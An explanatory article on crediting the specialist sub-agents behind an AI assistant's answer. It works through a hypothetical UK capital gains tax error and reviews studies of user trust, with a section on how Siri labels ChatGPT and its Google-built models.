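# Crediting the specialist agents behind an AI assistant's answer

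## How an assistant with specialist agents answers, and what crediting them means

An AI assistant is a program that people talk to in ordinary language, usually to get a question answered or a job done. Many assistants now use several agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can use tools such as a search engine. The lead agent, which developers often call the orchestrator, receives the request, divides up the work and usually writes the final answer. The others are specialist agents, or sub-agents, each with a narrow job such as searching the web, doing sums or looking up legal rules. The user normally sees only a single reply in one chat window.

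Crediting specialist agents means showing the user which agent contributed which part of the answer, or using that information to reward whoever made the agent. Some researchers and designers want assistants to do this. Others think an assistant should speak with one voice, and that one party should be responsible for everything in the reply.

### A tax question with one wrong figure

Suppose a user in Britain owns a flat that she rents out, and she asks her assistant how much tax she would owe if she sold it this year. The renting matters because people who sell the only home they have ever lived in usually owe nothing, according to the government's guidance in *Tax when you sell your home*. She has told the assistant that her gain would be £60,000 after costs. Her salary is high enough that the higher of the two tax rates would apply to the whole gain.

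The lead agent splits the request in two. It asks a rules agent for the tax-free allowance and the rate, and then sends both to a calculator agent. The rules agent returns a rate of 24%, which is right, and an allowance of £12,300, which is out of date. The government's page on *Capital Gains Tax rates and allowances* gives £12,300 for the tax year 2022 to 2023, £6,000 for the next year and £3,000 for every year since, including 2026 to 2027. The calculator agent does its sum correctly:

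(£60,000 − £12,300) × 24% = £11,448

The lead agent then writes in a fluent reply that she would owe about £11,448, which is 24% of her gain after the £12,300 allowance. With the correct allowance of £3,000, she would owe (£60,000 − £3,000) × 24% = £13,680. If she relies on the answer, she will set aside £2,232 too little.

The mistake is plausible. In 2026 Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 15 personal finance questions to five free AI tools. Two of the tools, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

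She can redo the arithmetic in the reply and find that it works, which if anything makes the answer more convincing. She can also look up the allowance, if it occurs to her to doubt it. A tax adviser would notice that no tax year ever combined a £12,300 allowance with a 24% rate, but most people selling a flat would not.

She cannot tell that two specialists took part, which of them supplied the allowance, or where the fault lies. The rules agent may have relied on an old web page. It may instead have returned the whole official table, and the lead agent read the wrong row. Or the lead agent may have asked for the wrong year. Any of these faults would put the same sentence on her screen, but a developer would have to fix each one differently.

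Nothing along the way caught the error either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government report, calls this pattern a cascading reliability failure, in which one agent passes on a wrong output and the next accepts it as valid. The report lists conditions that make this likely, including free-form text between agents and not checking the result against the user's overall task. It recommends replacing the free-form text with a fixed form. In its example, a booking agent that receives a plain sentence about a trip to Sydney guesses the departure airport and gets it wrong. When the agent receives a form with the airport field empty, it stops and asks. A field for the tax year might have prompted the same question here.

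### Who writes the reply

Developers have two common ways to connect a lead agent to its specialists. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* compares them and treats the choice as a decision about which agent owns the answer the user sees.

One way is to call the specialist as a tool. The lead agent sends it a limited task, gets a result back and carries on, much as a program calls a function. The guide's example is a research assistant that calls a summariser, and the invented tax answer was also produced this way. The other way is the handoff, in which the lead agent transfers the conversation and the specialist replies to the user. The guide's example is a triage agent that passes customers on to a billing agent or a refund agent. With a handoff, the rules agent would have taken over the chat and told the user about the allowance itself. Both designs are current, and OpenAI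 still lists handoffs among the features of its Agents SDK, a code library for building agents.

OpenAI recommends the tool call when the main agent "should stay responsible for the final answer". Here "responsible" refers to which agent writes the text, not to which company is liable for a mistake.

The choice of design affects how easy it is to give credit. After a handoff, one specialist writes the reply, so the interface only has to display that specialist's name. It may not do so, however, and the specialist may have called helpers of its own. After a tool call, the lead agent rewrites whatever it receives, so the rules agent's figure, the calculator's result and the lead agent's phrasing all end up in one sentence.

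Even then, the developer may have the agents' names. In OpenAI's Multi-agent feature, which is still in beta, a root agent starts sub-agents, lets them work in parallel and combines their findings. Each output item the developer receives carries an agent's name. The sample code shows the user only the root agent's text and sends the sub-agents' text, with name tags, to a separate log. Messages between agents arrive encrypted, so a developer who wanted to credit the sub-agents could see which agent wrote to which, but not what it wrote.

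These sub-agents also share the root agent's model and tools, so they are specialists only in the tasks they are assigned. In the guide's example, three sub-agents review a piece of code, one each for correctness, security and missing tests. Crediting the "security" sub-agent therefore names a task that the same model carried out. In other systems, a specialist may be a separate product from another company, so crediting it names a supplier.

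### Three questions about the £12,300

People who write about this subject often treat attribution, provenance and accountability as one question. Attribution states who contributed what. Provenance describes how the answer came about, from which sources and through which steps. Accountability means having to explain the outcome and bear its consequences, and it always falls on a person or an organisation.

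The terms used in the literature blur the line between attribution and accountability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines attribution as assigning "causal responsibility" to the agents, and to the people or organisations they act for, which is already close to accountability. One of the six components of *PROV-DM*, W3C's web standard for provenance records, deals with agents that bear responsibility for what they produced. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) opens with the question of who is accountable when a group of agents gives a harmful answer and no logs remain. The method it proposes hides a statistical signal in each agent's wording so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. This gives the auditor attribution, but not an answer to who is accountable for the harm.

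The tax example shows that settling one of the three can leave the other two open. Suppose the assistant had noted beside the allowance that it was "supplied by the rules agent". That would settle attribution for the figure, but the user still would not know whether the rules agent relied on an old page or answered a request for the wrong year. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes the same gap in the logs that developers keep. An entry can record that one agent called an outside service but omit that a different agent set the task. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain behind the action. The note also would not settle who has to deal with the missing £2,232.

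If the answer named no agents but linked the allowance to the official table, gave the row as 2022 to 2023 and showed the calculation, this provenance would let her spot the mistake in seconds. She still wouldn't know which agent picked the row, and the developer who has to repair the system would want to know that. A complete record on the W3C model would include both the source of the allowance and the agent that picked the row, but many records are incomplete.

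Accountability can be clear even when there is no record at all. In an article on the British government's tax and benefits chatbot, Which? explains that people who act on a wrong answer must still pay the tax they owe, and may face a penalty if they pay the wrong amount. Bad official advice binds the tax office only in narrow circumstances. A user of a commercial assistant would presumably do no better, so the flat owner owes £13,680 whichever agent went wrong. Whether the assistant's maker owes her anything in turn is a legal question, which a Canadian tribunal has considered in a case about an airline's chatbot. A company could also settle that question in advance by promising to cover any loss from a wrong answer, and it could keep the promise without finding out which agent was at fault.

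*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) argues that traces of who contributed what can serve as evidence in decisions about accountability but do not settle those decisions. Ye is writing about people who use AI, and one of the paper's two cases is peer review. A trace can show that a criticism of a paper came from a model, but not whether the reviewer understands the criticism and is prepared to defend it. This is a position paper and reports no experiment, but its reasoning applies fairly well to agents too. A log might prove that the rules agent supplied the £12,300 even if no company is willing to take responsibility for the figure.

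*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that when harm results from components that each followed their own rules, nobody can assign responsibility without a measurable causal record of what each component did. This argument looks strong for disputes among suppliers. If different companies built the assistant and the rules agent, and they disagree about who should pay for the error, they will need such a record. The argument looks much weaker for a dispute between the customer and the company she dealt with, because she doesn't need the record to know whom to complain to.

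### Why name the specialists at all

The reasons for credit are easy to state:

- The user learns what to check, which in the tax answer is the allowance and not the sum.
- Her trust can fall on the part that deserves it, so that one bad figure need not discredit a sound calculator, or a sound calculator lend weight to a bad figure.
- Developers can find and repair errors, a use that *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts alongside comparing workflows and removing agents that add little.
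- The assistant does not pass off the work of others as its own.
- Companies that make good specialists earn money or reputation from them, and so have a reason to keep making them.

Only some of these reasons for crediting agents require a label that users can see. Developers can use an internal log to repair the rules agent, and an assistant's maker can use one to pay a supplier. The reasons for showing users a label are checking, trust and honesty.

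The argument from trust can also backfire. One interviewee in *Who Did What?* (Rapp, Feick and colleagues, 2026) took the mention of a specialised agent as a sort of confirmation that the information was reliable. A user who reasons this way would trust the £12,300 figure more after learning that a rules agent had supplied it.

A record is needed even when the answer is correct. If the flat owner's gain had been only £2,500, she would have owed nothing under either allowance. The assistant's answer would have been right, but the wrong figure would have stayed in the system, where it could affect the next user's answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, concludes on similar grounds that a correct final answer is not enough for trust, and that systems should also show where their answers come from and where failures enter.

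All of these reasons are about how crediting the specialist benefits people, namely the user, the developer, and the company that built it. A reader who is certain that software has no interests can accept every one of them, because none depends on the rules agent wanting recognition or being wronged if it goes unmentioned.

### The case for a single voice

Against all this stands the plain fact that people like dealing with one assistant. *One Agent Too Many*, *One Agent Too Many* (2024)

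 compared a single interface, with the choice of agent made in the background, against one where users picked an agent themselves. Users significantly preferred the single interface, for its usability and for how well it performed. The finding supports one point of contact. It does not show that users want to be kept in the dark about who contributed, because the study did not compare a credited answer with an uncredited one.

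Labels also take up users' attention. Another person Rapp and colleagues interviewed liked a minimal notice about the agents because "I don't want to be overwhelmed with information". The list of names may be very long, since OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how many sub-agents a run can create or how many layers of them there can be. If they all run on the same model, the flat owner would learn almost nothing useful from a list of them. The simplest remedy is to have fewer agents, and OpenAI advises developers to start with one and add specialists only when they bring a material improvement.

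The stronger argument is that the user asked one assistant a question and should be able to hold one party accountable for the answer. She did not choose the rules agent and has no dealings with its maker. Attributing the allowance to another source can easily become an excuse. The company that picked the specialist could have tested it, and can catch an outdated figure far more easily than she can. On this view, the lead agent should check what it receives, and its provider should be responsible for the whole answer.

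That is a good argument for having one party answer, but a weaker one for leaving the specialists out. The lead agent could write that the allowance came from a rules agent, and the provider could still be responsible for all of it. Defenders of the plain reply can point out that the lead agent could get such a mention wrong, and that it may not be the most useful thing to add. In the tax case they would be right about the second point, because seeing "2022 to 2023" next to the allowance would have helped the flat owner more than the name of any agent.

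## Experiments on whether users judge an assistant better when its parts are named

Few experiments have looked at what people do with agents' names, so it is unclear whether a name would help the flat owner. Two experiments come close. In a simulated smart home, one faulty room changed students' trust in every room when a single voice spoke for the whole house, but only in the faulty room when each room had its own voice. In a working office assistant, users responded in much the same way to four different displays of the agents' contributions. Neither experiment compared a credited answer with the same answer uncredited, so the most basic comparison has yet to be made.

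### Four voices in a smart home

Psychologists who study automation ask how the failure of one part of a system affects people's trust in the whole. Suppose a car's cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust will trust the cruise control less and the lane-keeping as much as before, while a driver with system-wide trust will also change how much she trusts the lane-keeping, although nothing has gone wrong with it. People who want assistants to credit their agents hope for component-specific trust, so that a user who catches a wrong tax allowance doubts the rules agent but still relies on the calculator.

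People often don't trust or distrust each part of a system separately. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews the earlier experiments. In the 1990s, people running a simulated pasteurisation plant distrusted only the faulty subsystem. Most later studies, many of them with aircraft gauges or drones, found that one unreliable component also lowered trust in the reliable ones. Users then tended to work more slowly and make unnecessary checks.

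Researchers tried to stop this by making the components easier to tell apart. In a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues, half the participants worked with four drones of different colours, sizes and wing shapes, and half with four that looked alike. Trust was system-wide in both groups. Lopez and colleagues think that participants noticed the differences but still saw each one as just another drone. A different colour is no reason to expect a drone to perform differently from the others. In an earlier study, researchers had given people feedback on each component's performance. People no longer trusted all the components equally, but one bad component still lowered their trust in the good ones.

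Lopez and colleagues therefore tried names and voices, because people can treat different voices as different actors even when the voices come from the same device. Eighty-two undergraduates used a mock phone app to set the brightness of the lights in four rooms. On each trial they could move a room's slider themselves or let an assistant set the brightness. One group had a single assistant for the whole house, and the other had four, one per room, each with its own name and synthetic voice.

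Everything worked for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the automation for the living room was right only 60% of the time, while the other three rooms stayed perfect. After each trial the students heard whether the assistant had succeeded in each room they had left to it. They rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100, once after the first 12 trials and once at the end. These were the average ratings:

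| Room | One voice, before the fault | One voice, at the end | Four voices, before the fault | Four voices, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, only the living room's rating changed by a statistically significant amount. With one voice, all four ratings changed, but trust in the three good rooms went up, by nearly 20 points on average. Lopez and colleagues had not expected this increase, which was the reverse of what the drone and gauge studies had found. They cite an earlier finding that a reliable component can seem more trustworthy when people see it next to an unreliable one.

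The separate voices kept the rooms apart in students' minds, but it is doubtful that they made students better judges. The three good rooms never failed, yet students with four voices ended up rating them at about 42, compared with about 65 among students with one voice. The gap between the good rooms and the bad one was 44 points with one voice and only 18 with four. Lopez and colleagues concede that the one-voice group may simply have been matching its trust to how well each room worked. They prefer to call it system-wide trust, since ratings of the good rooms changed although those rooms performed as before. Because trust might rise with experience alone, deciding between the two readings would require a group for whom all four rooms worked perfectly to the end, which the experiment did not have.

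The results on how students used the assistants are harder to interpret. Both groups left the living room to the automation less often once it began to fail there, and the groups did not differ significantly in how their use changed (p = 0.295). The paper concludes that the number of voices did not affect use, but the averages differed in the three rooms where the automation never made a mistake. Students with one voice went from leaving those rooms to the assistant on about 34% of trials to about 51%, while students with four voices stayed near 35%. Individuals varied so much that this difference may be chance, but 82 people are too few to establish that the groups behaved alike. If the difference is real, students with four voices made less use of the three reliable assistants.

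The failure message also named the living room whichever voice delivered it, so both groups had attribution in the sense of knowing which part had failed. The four-voice students had a separate character to associate with the failure as well. This is relevant to commercial assistants such as Siri, where a designer could give an outside model its own voice, but a separate voice is different from a line of credit in a written answer.

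The task was also very easy. Students rated their confidence in doing it without help at over 90 out of 100, and they faced no time pressure and no penalty for errors. Lopez and colleagues suspect that these conditions partly explain why component-specific trust appeared at all. A busy person who has to rely on the whole system may not decide separately how much to trust each part.

### Four ways of crediting an office assistant

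Rapp and colleagues worked with an assistant much closer to the one in the tax example. A lead agent divided requests among specialists, all built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. To find pictures that conveyed what each specialist did, the team drew ten avatars with props, such as a magnifying glass over a book for finding facts, and asked 100 people online what each figure seemed to be good at. People saw six of the ten as having one distinct skill. The team picked four of those for the assistant, covering ideas, fact-finding, explaining a topic and analysing data, and added a neutral figure for small talk and error messages.

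They then recruited 124 people online and gave each of them one of four versions:

- Brief text: a note above the answer named the agents involved.
- Detailed text: the note also gave the purpose for which the assistant had used each agent.
- Merged avatar: one picture beside the whole answer combined the agents' symbols.
- Separate avatars: each agent's picture stood beside that agent's own contribution.

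Participants completed four tasks about an app for greener living. In one, they had to decide whether the company should keep developing an "Eco Habit Tracker" or "Community CO2 Challenges", and justify the choice. Each task took roughly five to seven minutes, and participants could earn a bonus of up to £2. Afterwards they filled in standard questionnaires on how satisfying the explanations were, how much they trusted the system and how demanding the work had been. They had also answered the trust questions beforehand, so the researchers could measure any change in trust.

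After exclusions, 121 people remained, between 28 and 32 for each version. Responses did not differ significantly between versions on any of the 21 questionnaire items. Trust changed by only 0.11 on average, on a scale where each item could shift by up to four points in either direction.

A null result can mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to find one. Rapp and colleagues report Bayes factors, which help to separate the two by comparing how likely the data are if the versions differ with how likely they are if they do not. For most of the workload items the Bayes factor was around 0.06, so the data were about sixteen times likelier if the versions made no difference. For one trust item it was 0.49, which favours "no difference" by only about two to one. The evidence that the four versions were about equally demanding is therefore fairly good, but the evidence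 that they had the same effect on trust is weak on several items.

The study probably could not have detected a modest effect. The paper doesn't report a sample size calculation. By the usual conventions, a comparison of four groups needs about 180 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, and about 1,100 for a small one. The team compared all four groups at once. Their hypotheses were about text against avatars and low detail against high detail, so they could have made better use of their sample by pooling the versions and comparing the 63 people who saw text with the 58 who saw avatars. By comparison, He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, recruited 372 people to compare four ways of displaying sources in a conversational assistant.

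All four versions credited the agents, so the experiment bears on how to show credit but not on whether to show it. A larger sample would not have fixed this. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues included a baseline without the feature being tested in their study of a related question, *Explaining Too Much?* (2026). They gave 559 people ten logic problems with an AI's answer alone, with its full reasoning shown first, or with a summary of the reasoning beside the answer. People who saw the summaries solved the problems about as well as those who saw only the answer. The study links overestimation to how appealing people found the reasoning, and concludes that displaying it is unlikely to make users well calibrated. Reasoning is not the same as credit, but the study suggests that users can like a display without judging any better because of it.

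Researchers could use a similar design to test the tax answer. They could show people the wrong reply on its own, with the agent's name, with the tax year and source, or with all three details, and count how many notice that the £12,300 is wrong. Rapp and colleagues did not count this, because their tasks were open-ended and they measured only what people said about the system.

### What the interviews add

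The team also interviewed 20 participants, five from each version, and their responses did differ between versions. Most who saw the brief text felt they had been dealing with a single agent. People saw the merged avatars as decoration. The detailed text helped one person find information, but another could not tell at first whether she was reading the answer or a note about the agents, and a third "blended it out".

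Participants responded most favorably to the version with separate avatars. One said he could go straight to the second answer if he only wanted fresh ideas. But this version also divided the reply into several messages, so the convenience may have come from the division rather than the avatars. Another participant was confused at first to get four or five responses when she had expected one. A designer can't easily divide the tax reply this way, because the lead agent has combined the allowance and the calculation in one sentence.

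The same brief note affected two participants' trust in opposite ways. It reminded one that the answers might be inaccurate, and it made the other more confident because several agents had taken part. A participant who had seen the separate avatars reasoned that if "all the angles check out" the answer is probably true. But the agents shared one underlying model and could easily share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

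Rapp and colleagues conclude that separate avatars may give users a clearer picture of which agent did what, but acknowledge that their questionnaires did not support this. The preference for separate avatars rests on five interviews analysed by a single researcher, so it is a reasonable lead for a further study but not much more.

### Why the two results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from feedback. In the smart home, students heard after every trial whether the assistant had succeeded in each room, and it kept failing in one of them, so they had many chances to learn how reliable each voice was. In the office assistant, the researchers had not made any agent unreliable, the questions had no single right answer, and nobody pointed out mistakes. Names let people connect their experience to a particular agent, but these participants had so little experience that they could know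 the fact-finding agent had contributed and still have no idea how good it was.

The choice of questions also affected what each study could detect. Lopez and colleagues asked about trust in each room separately, which is the only way to measure trust in individual components. Rapp and colleagues asked about trust in the system as a whole, so a participant who came to trust the data agent more and the ideas agent less could have given the same ratings as one who never noticed the avatars. Some interviewees said they relied more on one agent than on another, but the questionnaire did not measure this.

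The groups also differed more in the smart home study, which compared one character with four, than in the office study, where every assistant mentioned its agents somewhere. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgement. Feedback seems the most important, because without it users have no basis for judging the agents, even if the labels are perfect. Neither study measured whom participants held responsible for a mistake, which would matter to a manager who is accountable for an agent's work.

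### What it costs to show the agents

Even if names help somewhat, reading them takes effort. In 2026 Pareek, Govers and Kollerup had participants try information searches and logic problems with five interfaces, each of which showed the workings of a multi-agent system in a different way. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't rank the interfaces by how well people judged the answers. It found that the right amount of transparency depended on the task, the interface, and the user's expertise and general trust in AI. Participants weighed the benefit of seeing more of the process against the effort of taking it in. A fixed display of agents is therefore likely to show too much for some people and too little for others.

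*One Body, Many Minds* (Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which seven design experts reached a similar view. They watched a researcher talk to a robot with several agents behind its projected face. In one set-up, a lead agent did all the talking and its consultations with the other agents stayed hidden. In another, it handed the conversation to a specialist with a different face and voice. In the last, it consulted the specialists aloud before answering. The experts thought hidden agents were better for everyday requests and personal matters, such as planning a birthday party, and visible handoffs were better for complex jobs, such as organising an office event. They wanted open consultation to be available when a user asks for an explanation. One expert warned that using many agents for a simple request could make the system look incompetent.

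Some of the participants' ideas for telling the agents apart would raise trust for bad reasons. They suggested wrinkles to convey experience, or glasses for an accountant, and then worried about stereotypes. The flat owner could not tell from a rules agent's wrinkles whether its tax tables were current. These opinions come from one three-hour session, and Schömbs and colleagues present them as groundwork for user studies.

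*One Agent Too Many* reports the best-known results in favour of a single interface, from a test of voice assistants that predate today's language models. Nineteen people from a computer science department used two prototypes to ask questions of Alexa, Google Assistant, SoundHound's Houndify and a Ford in-car assistant called Adasa. One prototype sent each question to all four assistants and played the reply that best matched the question, while the other made the user pick an assistant before asking. The single interface scored 86 out of 100 for usability, against 56 for the version with a choice, and answered 71% of questions correctly, against 57%.

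Much of that large gap reflects the burden of choosing between unfamiliar assistants. None of the participants knew Adasa, and only one knew Houndify. One participant complained that picking was hard without knowing what each assistant could do. The program also had four replies to choose from, while a user who picked an assistant got only one. Everyone tried the single interface first, so the order may have affected the scores. The prototype could have added "answer from Houndify" to its replies without asking users to choose an assistant.

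Choosing which agents to consult can be useful when the user wants a range of opinions. *Perspectra* (2025) describes a forum in which people developing research ideas can call on particular expert agents by name and follow their arguments on a map. Its 18 participants also tried a group chat for comparison, and according to the paper's subtitle, choosing one's experts improves critical thinking. Disagreement is useful for developing research ideas, but not for finding a tax allowance, which has only one correct figure.

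### Pressure from several agents

Visible agents may also influence people simply because there are several of them. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had just over 90 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. The arguments were the same in every group, and when there were several agents, they took turns presenting them.

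When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved about half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one agent moved slightly away from it. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one, perhaps because people resisted when the pressure became too obvious. When asked, one person with one agent (3%), four with three agents (12%) and six with five agents (20%) said they had felt pressure to agree. These counts are small, so the percentages are unreliable, but ratings on a separate questionnaire also showed more pressure with five agents than with one.

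The extra agents did not make the arguments seem better informed. Participants in all three groups gave similar ratings on whether the agents had influenced them as a source of information. Song and colleagues suggest that people saw several agents sharing one opinion as repetition, but still felt pressured by them. One participant compared the agents to a high-school clique.

The experiment was designed to produce this effect. A host agent pointed out that the others agreed with one another, which made at least two participants feel like outsiders. Participants in the five-agent group were also about seven years younger on average than those in the other groups, and the study found that younger people in that group felt more pressure. Specialists that each supply one part of an answer don't argue with the user together. The closest match in an ordinary assistant would be a display in which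 several agents appear to endorse the same conclusion, as they did for the office assistant user who was reassured when everything checked out from all angles.

### What this predicts for the tax answer

This evidence suggests that adding the note "allowance supplied by the rules agent" to the flat owner's reply would probably not have helped her find the mistake. An announcement told the smart-home students about each failure, but she would not get one. Some of the people who tried the office assistant ignored such notes, and others took them as a reason for confidence. She might well do either and set aside £11,448.

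The note could matter more after she finds out, for instance when the tax bill arrives. If she uses the assistant regularly and its agents keep the same names, she may come to doubt the rules agent without thinking less of the calculator. If everything comes from one voice, her opinion of the calculator may change too. The gauge and drone experiments suggest she would trust it less, but the smart home experiment suggests she might trust it more. One wrong allowance is also far less evidence than 48 trials with a room that keeps failing.

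Listing both the rules agent and the calculator as support for the £11,448 could do harm, because she might feel that two specialists had confirmed the figure. The calculator had only multiplied what it received and had never checked the allowance.

This assumes that the label names the right component. In the smart home it always did, because the failures attributed to the living room came from the living room. In the tax case, the rules agent may have returned the whole official table and the lead agent may have read the wrong row. A user with component-specific trust would then lose trust in the rules agent and keep trusting the lead agent, which made the error.

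## Siri and the outside models behind its answers

Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones and computers, relies on two outside suppliers. OpenAI's ChatGPT appears under its own name, and users have to choose it. Google's Gemini models underlie Siri's own answers, which appear under Siri's name. If the flat owner had put her tax question to her phone, she would have known if ChatGPT had answered it, but probably not if Gemini had been behind the answer.

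Both arrangements are part of iOS 27, the iPhone software that Apple released in September 2026. It includes a rebuilt assistant called Siri AI, which Apple labels a beta.

### What users see when ChatGPT answers

ChatGPT is an optional extension that people turn on in Settings. The older Siri, which still runs on phones without Siri AI, can suggest ChatGPT for a question and ask permission to send it, but users can turn that confirmation off. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, Siri AI sends a prompt, photo or file to ChatGPT only if the user asks for ChatGPT, and no setting removes this requirement.

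In the new Siri app, the user holds a finger on the text field and picks ChatGPT from a menu. In the beta version Biswas describes in *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app*, the words in the field then changed from "Ask Siri" to "Ask ChatGPT", which labeled the question more than the answer. When Biswas asked "Who are you?", ChatGPT replied that it was ChatGPT, but the follow-up "Is it the Siri app?" switched the app back to Siri. Starting a new conversation or reopening the app did the same.

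Mendes found in an earlier beta that neither Siri nor ChatGPT could see what the other had said (*Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch*). A user who wanted ChatGPT to check Siri's tax calculation would have had to retype all the figures. Apple may have changed some of this before the release.

Choosing ChatGPT also changes who holds the user's data. Apple sends OpenAI the request, any attachments and a few details such as the time zone and type of device, but hides the phone's IP address. If the user isn't signed in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI must not train its models on the request, and must not store it unless the law requires it. If the user is signed in, OpenAI's own policies apply, and Apple's December 2025 notice *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* warns that OpenAI may log requests and train on them.

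### What users see when Siri answers

Apple has publicly acknowledged Google's part in Siri. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Gemini models would help power a more personal Siri, as Bitdefender's *Apple Taps Google's Gemini to Power Siri, Says Privacy Remains a Priority* reports. In a technical article in June, Apple did not mention Gemini, but it described its five new models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and said that the most capable one runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

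Users learn even less from Apple's privacy notices. *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, has a section on ChatGPT but mentions Google only as a service to which people can send a camera image for a search. A September notice on Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features, mentions neither Google nor Gemini. Mendes and Biswas both describe a menu in the Siri app that offers Siri and ChatGPT, and neither reports a Gemini label. The name may still appear somewhere in iOS 27, but someone who read that menu and the two notices would not learn that Gemini was involved in her answer.

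An accurate label is also hard to choose because sources describe the models differently. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* calls the model behind Siri AI a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes Apple's models as custom-built and distilled from Gemini, meaning that engineers trained them to imitate a Gemini model's outputs. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* rejects the name Gemini for them and calls them Apple models refined with data from Google's models.

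Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said in June that "the amount of Google Assistant we use is none," according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Luis A.'s *Apple quiere dejarlo claro* (2026) reports that he also said Siri does not use the models Google offers its own customers, or Google Search as a source of knowledge. The label "Answered by Gemini" would therefore probably mislead users, while "built with Google" would be true.

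Even that label would leave out most of what goes into an answer. Siri's lead agent, which Apple calls the System Orchestrator, decides what each request needs. It can use apps, an index of the user's files and messages, and whatever is on the screen. Siri can also search the web. If Siri gave the flat owner a £12,300 allowance, the figure might have come from an old web page that no Google model helped choose.

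### The unreleased Extensions system

Apple has built a way for other companies' models to work inside Siri as ChatGPT does. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that people who had installed an app such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini would be able to send it questions through Siri, according to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri*. By June, a settings panel and an App Store section for the feature existed, but Apple had switched both off and did not mention them at its developer conference. The Next Web suggests that Apple wanted to avoid trouble with European regulators and OpenAI, and to let people judge Siri AI on its own first.

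The code was still there when iOS 27 came out in September, but users still could not use it. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri with Claude* (2026) describes how a programmer known as pdfu got it working on a Mac and asked Siri to have Claude create a reminder. Claude interpreted the request, and Siri then made the reminder. According to pdfu, a second system would let an outside model replace the one on Siri's servers. The outside model would prepare the answer, and Siri would present it in its own window or voice.

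In May, in a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, Bloomberg had instead reported that users could pick one voice for Apple's own answers and another for those from an outside model such as Claude. According to iDrop News' *iOS 27 May Let You Choose Your Own 'Siri Replacement'*, this would be meant to help people tell which model was speaking. The smart-home experiment gives the idea some support, since different voices kept students' trust in each room separate. But a voice can identify only one contributor, and the reminder had two. If it had gone off at the wrong time, neither voice would have shown whether Claude had misread the request or Siri had set the reminder incorrectly.

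Apple also opens Siri to other companies in ways that are separate from this system. Hardy (2026) reports in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* that Apple began letting developers connect their apps to Siri AI in November. These connections let Siri do things inside an app, but they do not let the user choose which model answers.

| Feature | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
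| ChatGPT as a named extension | Released |
| Siri AI, on models built with Google | Released as a beta, in English first and not on iPhones in the EU |
| Apps that carry out actions for Siri AI | In testing, with App Store submissions due in spring |
| Choosing Claude or Gemini inside Siri | In the code of iOS 27, but unavailable to users in September; Apple's October notice names only ChatGPT |
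| A separate voice for outside models | Reported in May; absent from Apple's notices |

### Whether Siri misleads people by answering as Siri

Critics of the single voice can argue that a reply in Siri's name implies that Apple produced it. Most people know that Apple and Google are rivals, and few would guess that Google had helped to build Siri. If the user would have acted differently had she known, the omission has misled her, even though every word on the screen is true.

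Apple's defenders can reply that companies often sell other firms' work under their own names. Supermarkets put their labels on biscuits made in other companies' factories, and shoppers don't feel cheated when they find out. They can see from the label which company chose the biscuits and will handle complaints. Siri's name serves the same purpose, and Apple was much more involved than a company that relabels a finished product. It had the models built to its own design, tests them, and lets its devices connect only to server software that it has signed, as an executive explains in Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026).

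Users tell an assistant private things, such as their salary, so biscuits are a poor comparison when it comes to privacy. The argument for naming ChatGPT is overwhelming, because the request goes to another company under that company's rules, and users can't agree to that without knowing which company it is.

If Apple's safeguards work, Google cannot read what people ask Siri AI. Requests sent to servers go through Private Cloud Compute, which Apple says does not store them or let anyone read them, including Apple. Apple's agreement with Google also bars Google from training on Apple customers' requests, according to 9to5Mac. A Gemini label on every answer could then do harm by making people wrongly think that Google was reading their messages.

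Some people would still prefer not to have their data on Google's machines, however well Apple protects it. The privacy notices describe Private Cloud Compute without mentioning that part of it runs in Google's data centres, an omission Apple could fix with one more sentence. Users can turn on and export a log of the requests that leave their phone, which Apple says covers both Private Cloud Compute and the extensions. This log is a kind of provenance record, which few assistants offer to ordinary users. But the notice does not say whether the log separates requests handled in Apple's data centres from those handled in Google's.

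The supplier's name is a limited guide to Siri's reliability. A user who had read that Gemini was good or bad at tax questions could not assume the same of Siri, which runs on a custom model and adds its own searches. She needs to know how well Apple checks the result. When Apple had people compare answers from its main server model with those from the 2025 version, they preferred the new answers on 64.7% of prompts and the old ones on 8.7%. That is a large improvement, but it does not measure how often Siri gets a fact right. The graders assess truthfulness among other things, but Apple's article gives no separate score for it.

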